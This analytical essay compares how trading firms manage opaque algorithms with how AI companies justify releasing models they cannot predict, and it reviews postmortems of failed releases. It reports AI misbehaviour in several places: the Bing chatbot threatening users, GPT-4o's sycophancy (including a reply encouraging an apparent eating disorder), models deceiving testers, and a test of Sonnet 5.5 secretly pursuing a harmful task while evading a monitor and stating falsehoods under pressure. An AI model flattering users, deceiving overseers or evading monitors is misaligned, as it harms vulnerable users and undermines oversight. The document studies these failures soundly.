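The comparison is fair up to a point. Nick Leeson, whose unauthorised trades brought down Barings bank in 1995, was hardly transparent to his employers, and a firm can limit how much a person or a program may buy without knowing how either makes decisions. But a manager can ask a human trader why they are buying and warn them that an election next week may upset the market. The trader may lie, but the manager can compare the answer with what the trader does next.

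*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) provides the strongest evidence of how a firm can manage without an explanation. It draws on 189 interviews across the industry and a study of Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff that trades its own money. Since 2014, the firm has used only strategies that its machine-learning system develops. Min and Borch interviewed 18 people there, visited three times and read confidential incident reports. They focus on how the firm controls risk and say less about why it gave up strategies designed by people.

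Researchers found that firms across the industry normally backtest a new strategy and then release it gradually. Their kill switches cancel all outstanding orders. Another common limit is the stop-loss order, which automatically sells a holding once its losses pass a set level.

Some of these limits are more reliable than others. Suppose a firm gives a new model $1 million to buy shares, forbids it to borrow, and sets a stop-loss at $50,000. The firm knows that the model cannot lose more than $1 million, whatever happens. It also expects to lose no more than about $50,000, but only if someone will buy the shares at close to the stop-loss price. If the model has put everything into one share and the price drops from $100 to $80 before anyone will buy, the firm loses $200,000. Firms that borrow, or that trade contracts that require only a small deposit, can lose more than they put in.

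In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor tested Tyler Capital's limits by cutting both of the transatlantic cables the firm used to monitor its trading. The trading system kept working because it ran on a server near the exchange's computers in Illinois, but staff in London could no longer watch its orders closely. They tried a slower monitoring tool from the exchange. The head of trading decided it was not good enough and used the kill switch, although nothing was wrong with the trading system. The connection was down for about twelve hours.

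The firm gave up possible profits when it could no longer see what its system was doing, which is better evidence than anything it could have said in an interview. But staff took almost 30 minutes to stop trading, not much less than the 45 minutes in which Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012. Min and Borch think most firms would react much faster to a fault in the trading system itself.

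In 2018 Tyler Capital also hired a law firm to simulate a disaster, in which several strategies combined to cause a market panic, and then to question staff as a regulator would. The staff had to loosen some of the controls to make the disaster possible. The lawyers concluded that the protections were "extremely strong". That is reassuring about the disaster they imagined, but a real one might start with something nobody had thought of. Min and Borch believe that Tyler Capital has gone further than most firms, and suggest that it may have agreed to be named because it hoped to set a standard for the industry.

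### Why a good record counts for more in trading

Trading firms have a better case than most companies for relying on good past results, because a program that trades often produces many results quickly. High-frequency traders earn on average only two or three cents on each contract they trade, according to Lange. Suppose a program averages two cents a trade, with a standard deviation of 100 cents. After n trades, the standard error of the average is 100/√n cents. The firm needs 10,000 trades for the two-cent profit to be twice the standard error, a common minimum for ruling out luck.

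A program that trades 10,000 times a day makes as many trades in one day as a program that trades once a day makes in about 40 years. This overstates the faster program's advantage, because trades made on the same day are not independent. They may all profit from the same rising market, so the firm would be wise to wait for some quiet days and some bad ones. It can still learn in weeks or months what a slower trader might not learn in a career.

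Trading firms also measure their results in money. Practitioners can argue about whether a chatbot is patronising or what a groundedness score of 0.5 means, but a trading firm that has lost $200,000 knows how bad that is. It usually finds out soon, without the finance engineer's two-week wait.

Much of the loss falls on the firm. Min and Borch note that the owners of smaller trading firms often have their own money at stake, which gives them a strong incentive to keep their systems reliable. This makes their decision to trade with an opaque model more credible than a similar decision by a company whose customers would suffer most of the harm. The argument applies less to hedge funds, which invest clients' money, and may not apply to every employee. Someone who gets a bonus after a good year but does not repay it after a bad one may be happy to run a model that their employer ought to refuse.

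### Market shocks and harm to others

A good record is weak evidence of how a model will perform in events that have not happened yet. Suppose a model makes $10,000 on each of 250 trading days, or $2.5 million a year, but would lose $30 million in a market crash. If the chance of a crash is 10% a year, the expected loss from crashes is $3 million a year, so the model loses $500,000 a year on average. Yet a firm that ran it for three years would have a 0.9³, or about 73%, chance of avoiding a crash and seeing only profit.

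A trader who understood the strategy might notice the danger. If the model was in effect selling insurance against crashes, for example, the trader would know to expect steady profits before a large loss. When the model is opaque, the firm can judge it only by its past results. Hansen and Borch similarly argue that people who do not understand a model's basic logic will struggle to foresee how it will react to events like the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic.

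Loss limits can make up for some of this ignorance. If the firm could reliably stop the model after a $1 million loss, crashes would cost it only $100,000 a year on average, and the model would be well worth running. But the firm would be relying more on the limit than on the model's track record, and a stop-loss is least dependable in a crash, when few people want to buy.

A firm's record also leaves out the losses that the firm causes other people. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US markets lost about $1 trillion in value in less than half an hour. The official investigation traced it to a mutual fund that had used an automated program to sell $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value depended on the S&P 500 share index. Other programs treated the selling as a sign that prices would fall further, and sold too. The problem was how the programs interacted, not that they were opaque.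 Min and Borch point out that even programs that follow rules written by people can interact in ways that nobody predicts.

Some of the firms' safety measures may have made the crash worse. Trading firms receive prices directly from each exchange and check them against a slower public feed. That afternoon, the New York Stock Exchange's public data for several stocks ran more than 20 seconds late on average. Many firms' programs detected the mismatch and automatically stopped trading, which left fewer buyers in a falling market. US regulators concluded that these pauses did not play a dominant role, but later researchers argued that the data problem was a critical part of the crash.

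Stop-loss orders can cause a similar spiral. One firm's order sells shares and pushes the price down, which triggers another firm's order. None of the firms can see this coming, because the orders stay hidden until the price reaches them. A firm might get through such a day with a small loss and conclude, correctly from its own point of view, that its controls had worked. The executive whose program sold everything when it did not recognise a price move had a sensible rule for protecting his firm, but if every firm follows that rule on the same afternoon, there will be no buyers.

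## What AI companies say when they release a model

AI companies have to publicly defend releasing models they cannot predict, because they release them to millions of people, and journalists, politicians and former employees question the decision. A trading firm that runs a model it cannot explain seldom has to do this. At AI companies, most of the answers come from executives rather than the engineers who test the models.

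### Microsoft's explanation of the Bing chatbot

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to its Bing search engine. Within days, users were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. It told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

Microsoft gave its explanation in a blog post on 15 February, about a week after the launch. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers that did not fit the tone its designers wanted. The company also admitted it had not fully foreseen that people would chat with Bing for entertainment. It argued that it needed to learn from use, writing that "this can't be done solely in the lab", and that the damage was limited because most users would never run into the problem.

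This is only half convincing. Nobody could have listed everything the public would type, but a long conversation is an ordinary input, and a few employees asking 20 questions in a row might well have found the problem before the launch. Microsoft did at least act quickly. Two days after the post, it limited users to five questions per session.

Microsoft did not mention in the post what it stood to gain, although it had been open about this elsewhere. At the launch, it told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance".

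### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI has made the fullest public argument for releasing models it cannot predict. It calls its policy iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, watching how people use it, improving the safeguards and then releasing a more capable one.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, OpenAI described how it hoped to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It wrote that "we cannot predict exactly what will happen" and that most expert predictions had been wrong so far. It therefore wanted to release less powerful systems first, so that nobody would have just one chance to get it right. It also gave the net-benefit reason, that it expected more use of AI to do good on the whole.

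OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) appeared in April, three weeks after the release of GPT-4. The company had spent more than six months making that model safer, but conceded that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. It also argued that damage would be limited because it releases new systems gradually and with substantial safeguards.

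Both statements claim that OpenAI learns about its model from how people use it, and that everyone else adapts gradually between releases, for example by rewriting exam rules or passing laws. These claims need separate evidence. A company could learn a great deal from 10,000 testers who had signed confidentiality agreements without giving society anything to adapt to. It could also publish demonstrations of a model without releasing it, which would give schools and governments some warning but teach the company little about how people use it.

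Learning quickly from releases and giving people time to adapt can conflict. OpenAI wanted a "tight feedback loop of rapid learning", which favours frequent releases, but adaptation requires enough time between them. If a school takes a year to adjust to one model and the next arrives after three months, the school gains little from the next model being only slightly better.

OpenAI has good evidence that it learns from use. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI worried a lot about disinformation before it gave developers access to GPT-3, an earlier language model. The company then caught people using the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products. Some of these uses were unexpected or much more common than expected. OpenAI could find them because it ran the model on its own computers and could see what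 customers were doing.

The evidence for adaptation is thinner. OpenAI said in April 2023 that people had joined the debate about AI more effectively because they had used it themselves. This is plausible, but debate is only the beginning of adaptation. Nobody can observe how the same society would have coped with a later, larger release.

A release that teaches OpenAI about misuse also benefits the company commercially. It brings in subscribers, and OpenAI noted in the same statement that ChatGPT improves through further training on users' conversations. These benefits do not make the argument wrong, but they give OpenAI a reason to release widely even if it learns nothing about safety.

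*Planning for AGI and beyond* did address this incentive. OpenAI said it had capped shareholders' returns so that they would not push it to "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

### Small steps and large ones

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* tied the policy of releasing models to a theory of how AI progresses. OpenAI had come to believe that AGI would arrive through a series of steadily more useful systems, and that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If AGI instead arrived in one sudden jump, today's systems would mainly be useful for practising caution. OpenAI gave three reasons for releasing models: learning about safety and misuse, giving society time to adapt, and putting the benefits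 into people's hands.

The argument depends on each model resembling the one before it. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes between them (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He was not convinced that OpenAI's models would differ so little. OpenAI itself had warned that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

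OpenAI expected that within a few years AI would begin to make the world more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, objects in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that being able to predict such a change would not make it safe. People can see a tidal wave an hour away and still not have time to build a wall, and smooth progress likewise helps society adapt only if it is slow enough.

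In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made a similar assumption more cautiously. They relied on general ability growing without large, sudden jumps, because this lets researchers test their safety methods as models improve. They wrote that if the assumption failed, and a single step led from current chatbots to a system that could replace all human work, it would very likely bring "some major problem that we failed to foresee".

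OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. In 2025 it listed alternatives, such as giving a model only to trusted users, or releasing tools that the model had developed but not the model itself. These would still allow some learning from use, but they would do much less to help people adapt, since most people would never use the model.

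### Brundage on the burden of proof

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI before leaving the company, praised most of the March 2025 post but attacked its account of GPT-2, a language model whose full release OpenAI had delayed in 2019. OpenAI now presented that delay as an example of outsized caution that made sense only if progress came in sudden jumps. Brundage, who had been closely involved, said that none of this caution rested on expecting a jump. He said the release was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one.

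He was more worried about the new story's apparent implication that concerns were alarmist, and the company could keep shipping, unless somebody had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

Brundage also pointed out that caution can be right even if the feared harm never happens. Suppose a release has a 5% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a delay that would prevent it costs $1 million. The expected harm is $5 million, so the company should wait, even though the release would be harmless 19 times out of 20. GPT-2's harmlessness is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was too careful in 2019, and even weaker evidence about how careful it should be with a far more capable model.

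OpenAI did not respond when Nolan asked for comment, but its post contains a fair reply. The company wrote that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize", and that it looks for dangerous behaviour in secure tests even when nobody has seen it in real use, which a company that demanded overwhelming evidence would not do. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive came closer to accepting the burden of proof. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promised that OpenAI would lean towards caution when it was uncertain and loosen its restrictions as evidence came in.

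Altman was writing there about how much freedom to give users, and did not say what evidence OpenAI would need before releasing a model. Brundage was right about the GPT-2 passage, but OpenAI's general promises can't establish whether he was right about the company. That depends on how it behaves when the evidence is unclear.

OpenAI seems to have moved closer to Brundage's account of GPT-2's history. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted a version of the post in which OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2 and treated it with "disproportionate" caution. The current version has "initially didn't release" and "outsized", so the company appears to have edited the passage. In 2026, Altman moved further towards Brundage's account by saying that the GPT-2 experience led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, though he still called the original worry "misplaced".

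In the same essay, Altman admitted that he expected the behaviour of advanced AI to become "increasingly difficult to predict", and he responded with more iterative deployment. But if each model is harder to predict than the last, lessons from the last one may also be less useful. He did allow for periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

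### The comparison with drug approval

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public" that no other industry would be allowed to do. Critics often make the comparison with medicine. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of AI companies, told the US Senate in May 2023 that AI needed a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration carries out for drugs.

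AI companies mostly decide for themselves when their evidence is good enough to release a model. A drug company, by contrast, tests a new drug on a few dozen people, then on up to several hundred, and then usually on several hundred to 3,000. The participants know they are in an experiment, and doctors monitor them. The company must then persuade the FDA that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks, and the drug stays off the market if the evidence is unclear.

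Regulators also learn some things about a drug only after they approve it. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of producing at least one case. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after approval, and sometimes withdraw a drug that passed every trial. Critics who compare AI releases to drug approval cannot expect a similar process to eliminate surprises.

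OpenAI's best reply is that a chatbot has no single purpose to test. A trial can measure whether a pill lowers blood pressure, but the company says it cannot foresee everything people will do with a model. Models also change much faster than drugs, so a five-year trial would produce careful evidence about an obsolete chatbot. Meanwhile, people who would have benefited from the chatbot would go without it, as patients do when a good drug is delayed.

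This reply explains why a trial would be incomplete, but not why the maker should judge the results. An outside body could still decide whether six months of testing had been enough. The comparison is also stronger for some uses than others. A company that sells a chatbot to treat depression has a purpose, a group of patients and a measurable result, so it could run something very like a drug trial, but the maker of a general writing assistant would struggle to say what the trial should measure.

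### Anthropic and the cautious developer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has admitted as openly as any AI company that it does not fully understand them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, its chief executive, Amodei, wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He compared training a model to growing a plant. The grower chooses the soil and the trellis, but not where each leaf will go. He said developers cannot meaningfully predict whether a model will take harmful actions that nobody intended, and struggle to rule such actions out, because they cannot follow what happens inside it.

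Amodei thought opacity also made the danger hard to prove. Developers cannot catch a model planning to deceive them if they cannot read its plans, so people disagree about whether the threat is serious or speculative. Testing the model from outside has limited value, because a deceptive model may also deceive its testers. Amodei compared such testing to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

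Amodei's proposed solution was interpretability, research into what the numbers inside a model represent. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, but believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more. Amodei would bet on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. On those dates, such AI could arrive at least three years before the MRI. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

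Amodei did not conclude that Anthropic should stop. He said of AI progress, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to describe how it wants its models to behave, Anthropic applies this reasoning to itself and calls its position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others. It says that commercial success pays for research on the most capable models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms.

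This is the most developed form of the competition reason. It holds only if four claims are true, and each can be disputed: powerful AI is coming whether or not this company builds it; the company is more careful than whoever would take its place; being at the frontier gives it influence that it could not get by doing research on older models or advising governments; and its presence does not speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit. The last claim is especially hard to check, because a rival that moves up a release will seldom say whose model prompted it.

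Nearly every developer can also make the argument about itself. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, all five will stay in the race, and at most one of them can be right. Outsiders would have to judge each company by its conduct, such as whether it gives up sales that a less careful company would have taken.

Even if the bet is sound, it only supports having a model near the frontier, not releasing a particular model at a particular time. Amodei thought some delay was possible. He argued that if export controls on chips gave democratic countries a lead of a year or two over China, they could use part of that time to work on interpretability. Without such a lead, he expected competition between governments to make any slowdown essentially impossible.

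Anthropic also stood to gain from the interpretability research Amodei was promoting. He wrote that the company would try to use interpretability to win customers in industries that need explanations, such as mortgage lending, where the law can require a lender to explain its decisions. So some buyers already turn down opaque models, as the managers of the British hedge fund did.

### The release of Claude Sonnet 5.5

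Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model for coding and office work, on 28 September 2026. Its automated audit of the model's behaviour in about 1,850 scenarios found no evidence that the model pursued goals that conflicted with its users' intentions. *Claude Sonnet 5.5 gets faster without a price hike* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company also acknowledged that its tests cannot detect every failure. Six days earlier, Anthropic had made a similar admission in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), which says that the company had extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, "though it still has limits".

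Anthropic justified releasing Sonnet 5.5 mainly by arguing that it was no worse than models already on sale. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that the model matched or improved on Sonnet 5 on most measures of alignment. In the summary of safety tests on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reasoned that Sonnet 5.5 had not reached the company's higher danger thresholds for weapons or autonomous research, because it was less capable on most tests than Opus 5.5, which had not reached them either.

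This is a version of the limited-damage argument, and it works well for some harms. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack gains little from a new model if a more capable one with the same safeguards came out the week before. The argument works less well for odd behaviour, because a less capable model can have its own failure modes. Sonnet 5.5 was more likely than Sonnet 5 to say something it believed was false when a user pressed it to. Another test measured whether Sonnet 5.5 could secretly carry out a harmful task alongside its assigned one. It almost never evaded an automated monitor that could read its reasoning. When the monitor could not read its reasoning, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded more often than Sonnet 5, though less often than Opus 5.5.

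The method also makes each release easier to justify than the last. Anthropic used Opus 5.5 as a reference point again when it released the smaller Haiku 5.5 in October. If testers missed a danger in the reference model, the case for releasing later models rests on the same mistake.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model as low, up from very low. The company attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. It gave Sonnet 5.5 the same rating and released it.

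This is consistent, since a company can reasonably accept a low risk. But "low" and "very low" could mean one chance in 1,000 or one in a million, so outsiders cannot judge whether the benefits were worth the risk. Anthropic gained a model that did the same work for up to 30% less than its predecessor, which should help it win customers.

### Warnings from Google, Meta and DeepSeek

Companies can also call a release a trial. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's product lead, told Maxwell Zeff that the model was an "experimental" release (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025). She said Google had already tested it for safety and wanted to release it in a limited way, get feedback and improve it before the full launch.

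She explained the release as a way to learn from use while limiting damage, but it was not very limited. Within a week, Google had opened the model to free Gemini users. It had much to gain, because the model had just topped a popular public ranking and Google was trying to catch up with ChatGPT. The model card appeared in mid-April.

In the model card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta warned that testing could not cover every scenario and that the model's outputs "cannot be predicted in advance". It added that this was true of all large language models, and told developers to run their own safety tests before building products on the model. This is mainly the disclosed-risk reason, but partly the unavoidable-failure one. Meta had previously said that it did not make its money by selling access to models. It hoped that developers would build on its technology instead of a rival's.

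The warning mattered more because anyone who accepted Meta's licence could download Llama 4 and run it on their own computers. Meta could not monitor all of this use or take back copies already downloaded, so OpenAI's arguments about monitoring and quick correction do not apply to Llama 4. When OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 that flattered its users, it could switch everyone back to the previous version within days.

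The Chinese company DeepSeek faced the same problem with R1, which it released for anyone to download in January 2025. In September, Guo and colleagues at the company published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* in *Nature*. They acknowledged that users could trick the model into giving dangerous instructions, such as plans for making explosives, and that a public model is "vulnerable to further fine-tuning" that could remove its protections. They rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, similar to that of an early GPT-4o, and rated it higher with the filters DeepSeek uses in its own service. They encouraged others who offer the model to add similar filters.

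This is partly an argument that the damage would be limited, but the people most likely to cause damage are also the least likely to install a filter. The fuller safety discussion came eight months after R1's release, too late to affect who had the model. DeepSeek had already benefited by then, as its app became the most downloaded free app on Apple's US store within about a week of the release.

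### Which reasons companies give in public

The table lists these statements by date. The last column is an inference from each company's business unless the company said it openly.

| Date and speaker | What they could not predict or rule out | Reasons given | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023, Microsoft | Long chats, and chats for fun | Learning from use, limited damage | Search advertising |
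| February 2023, OpenAI | How AGI will turn out | Learning from use, gradual adaptation, net benefit | Users and developers |
| April 2023, OpenAI | All uses and abuses | Learning from use, gradual adaptation, limited damage | Subscribers, conversations to train on |
| March 2025, OpenAI | Future alignment problems | Learning from use, gradual adaptation, net benefit | Subscribers, investment |
| April 2025, Google | Problems after a sudden jump in ability | Learning from use, limited damage | Ground on ChatGPT |
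| April 2025, Meta | Individual outputs | Disclosed risk, unavoidable failure | Developers who build on Llama |
| April 2025, Amodei | Harmful actions nobody intended | Competition | Customers who need explanations |
| September 2025, DeepSeek | Tampering by users | Limited damage, disclosed risk | Recognition and users |
| January 2026, Anthropic's constitution | Whether training has given a model the right values | Competition | Revenue and influence |
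| April 2026, Altman | New kinds of behaviour | Learning from use, gradual adaptation, net benefit | Users, money for data centres |
| September 2026, Anthropic | Failures that the tests miss | Limited damage | Customers for a cheaper model |

Learning from use appears as a reason for release in six of the 11 statements, and limited damage appears in five. Machine-learning engineers also gave or acted on these two reasons most. Gradual adaptation appears in four statements and net benefit in three, all from OpenAI. Competition appears in two, both from Anthropic, and disclosed risk in two, from companies that let people download their models. These are prominent statements, not a random sample, so the differences between companies are more informative than the exact totals.

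OpenAI mentions competition, but as a danger. In April 2023 it wanted global rules so that "no one cuts corners to get ahead". A company that called a race dangerous and then gave the race as its reason for releasing a model would be asked why it was racing.

None of these statements relies on good results so far, which traders relied on heavily. AI companies often replace a model within months and have little record to show for the new one, while a trading firm can point to a strategy that has made money for three years. Altman comes closest when he says the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced, but he is talking about a different and much weaker model.

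Nobody gave deadlines or revenue as a reason either, but they may still have mattered. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Microsoft discussed revenue with investors on the day it launched the Bing chatbot, but didn't mention it a week later when explaining the chatbot's behaviour to users.

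When companies do mention money in their safety statements, they treat it as a pressure to resist. OpenAI did this in 2023 when describing its cap on returns. Anthropic went further in Claude's constitution, writing that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with "more caution, less commercial pressure".

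## What postmortems of failed releases show

AI companies say before a release that their tests will miss some failures, and a good postmortem explains why the tests missed one. Five well-documented failures in trading, large software and AI, and two milder ones from 2026, help show whether nobody could have foreseen the trouble or the company skipped a precaution it knew about.

### Knight Capital

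In the summer of 2012, Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, so Knight had to update its order router, software that takes each customer's order and sends out smaller orders until it has filled the whole amount. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, reconstructed the failed release in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

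A flag, or on/off setting, activated the new code. Knight had reused this flag from Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg was meant to stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005, engineers moved the code that counted filled shares, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and the router's team had no written procedure for installing code, although other groups at Knight did. Installing the code in stages did not help either, because the exchange's programme had not started and there were no orders of the new kind that could have exposed the mistake.

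On 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for filled orders no longer worked. In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It lost over $460 million.

Knight had some warning. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The previous October, a trading desk had kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

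Senior staff saw the unwanted shares accumulating as soon as the market opened. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the router, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. A kill switch like Tyler Capital's would have cost Knight much less than the failure did. Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They then removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

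Knight bore most of the loss. Other investors also traded at distorted prices, which were better or worse than they would otherwise have got, and the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10%. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on brokers' risk controls.

### Faulty files at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. Between software updates, the company sends small files that describe new attack techniques. It released one of these files at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file crashed millions of computers, and Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* lists airlines, banks and healthcare services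 among those affected.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. The template for the file had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In tests and in earlier releases, the 21st field had always held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the software never had to look up the missing value. The new file had a specific criterion in that field, so the software looked for a 21st value, read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

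CrowdStrike had tested the template with 12 automated test cases and a stress test, but all of them used only a wildcard in the last field. The program that checked the new file before release was also written on the assumption that all 21 values would be there. The company then sent out the file without a staged release. Releasing it to a few computers first would almost certainly have exposed the fault, because an affected computer crashed the next time Windows reported the kind of activity the file dealt with. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1,000 computers, it would probably have seen them go offline within minutes.

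CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. But computers that kept crashing could not easily download a replacement, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. It took about ten days for 99% of the affected software to come back online.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, uses a machine-learning model to classify each visitor as a person or a bot. Every five minutes, its systems generate a file of the features, or visitor traits, that the model uses and send it across the whole network. On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the database began to list features more than once (Cloudflare, 2025). The file usually held about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past its limit of 200, and the software that reads the file crashed instead of rejecting it.

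Websites began to fail between 11:20 and 11:28 (Cloudflare gives both times), and an automated test detected the problem at 11:31. Engineers then needed three hours to restore most of the traffic. They were introducing the database change gradually, so their systems generated sometimes a good file and sometimes a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. This looked like an attack, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's computers, happened to go down at the same time. The engineers put an older file in place at 14:30, and everything was working again by 17:06.

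Cloudflare had released the database change gradually but sent the resulting file everywhere at once. It distributed the file quickly because attackers change their tactics quickly. But its software could have kept using the previous file when a new one was too long. Afterwards, Cloudflare promised to check its own files as strictly as a customer's. In a later post, it said its teams could already have released such files gradually, but that this took a lot of effort and they had not done it consistently. ThousandEyes, which monitors networks, notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, less than three weeks after the first.

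### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that had done well in most of the company's checks. The update reached all users the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger. ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". Someone who really had an eating disorder could have received the same reply.

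OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made a model too flattering. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One of the changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, so this signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

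OpenAI checked the model in four ways. It ran stored tests of maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. It ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. These staff were more concerned about tone and style, and did not name flattery as the problem.

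None of OpenAI's tests measured flattery, even though the company had been discussing the risk for a while, its published guidelines for models discouraged flattery, and some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot.

The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-ups and then judged it partly by counting them. Suppose users compare 10,000 pairs of answers and prefer the new model's answer 55% of the time. If users liked the two models equally, the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000), or 0.5 percentage points. The new model's share is ten standard errors above an even split, so luck can't explain it. A million comparisons would make OpenAI even surer that users like the answers, but wouldn't show whether the answers are good for them. A user may enjoy hearing that their business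 plan is brilliant, rate the answer highly, and regret it six months later.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update solely because testers were uneasy about it. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The decision to ship despite testers' misgivings was more reasonable than it looks now. Testers may well have misgivings about many updates that turn out to be fine. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers have misgivings about 90% of the bad ones and 50% of the good ones. When they have misgivings, the chance that the update is bad is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45), or about 17%. A company that abandoned every such update would lose five good ones for each bad one it stopped.

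But OpenAI could have delayed the update without abandoning it. In a week, it could have asked the testers which answers bothered them, looked for what those answers had in common and written a test for it. A 17% chance of trouble would easily have justified the wait. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so users would not have missed much.

By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. That response was quick for a problem that does not crash anything. But OpenAI had expanded the release from a small test group to everyone in about a day, which left little time to notice a change that people might recognise only after several conversations.

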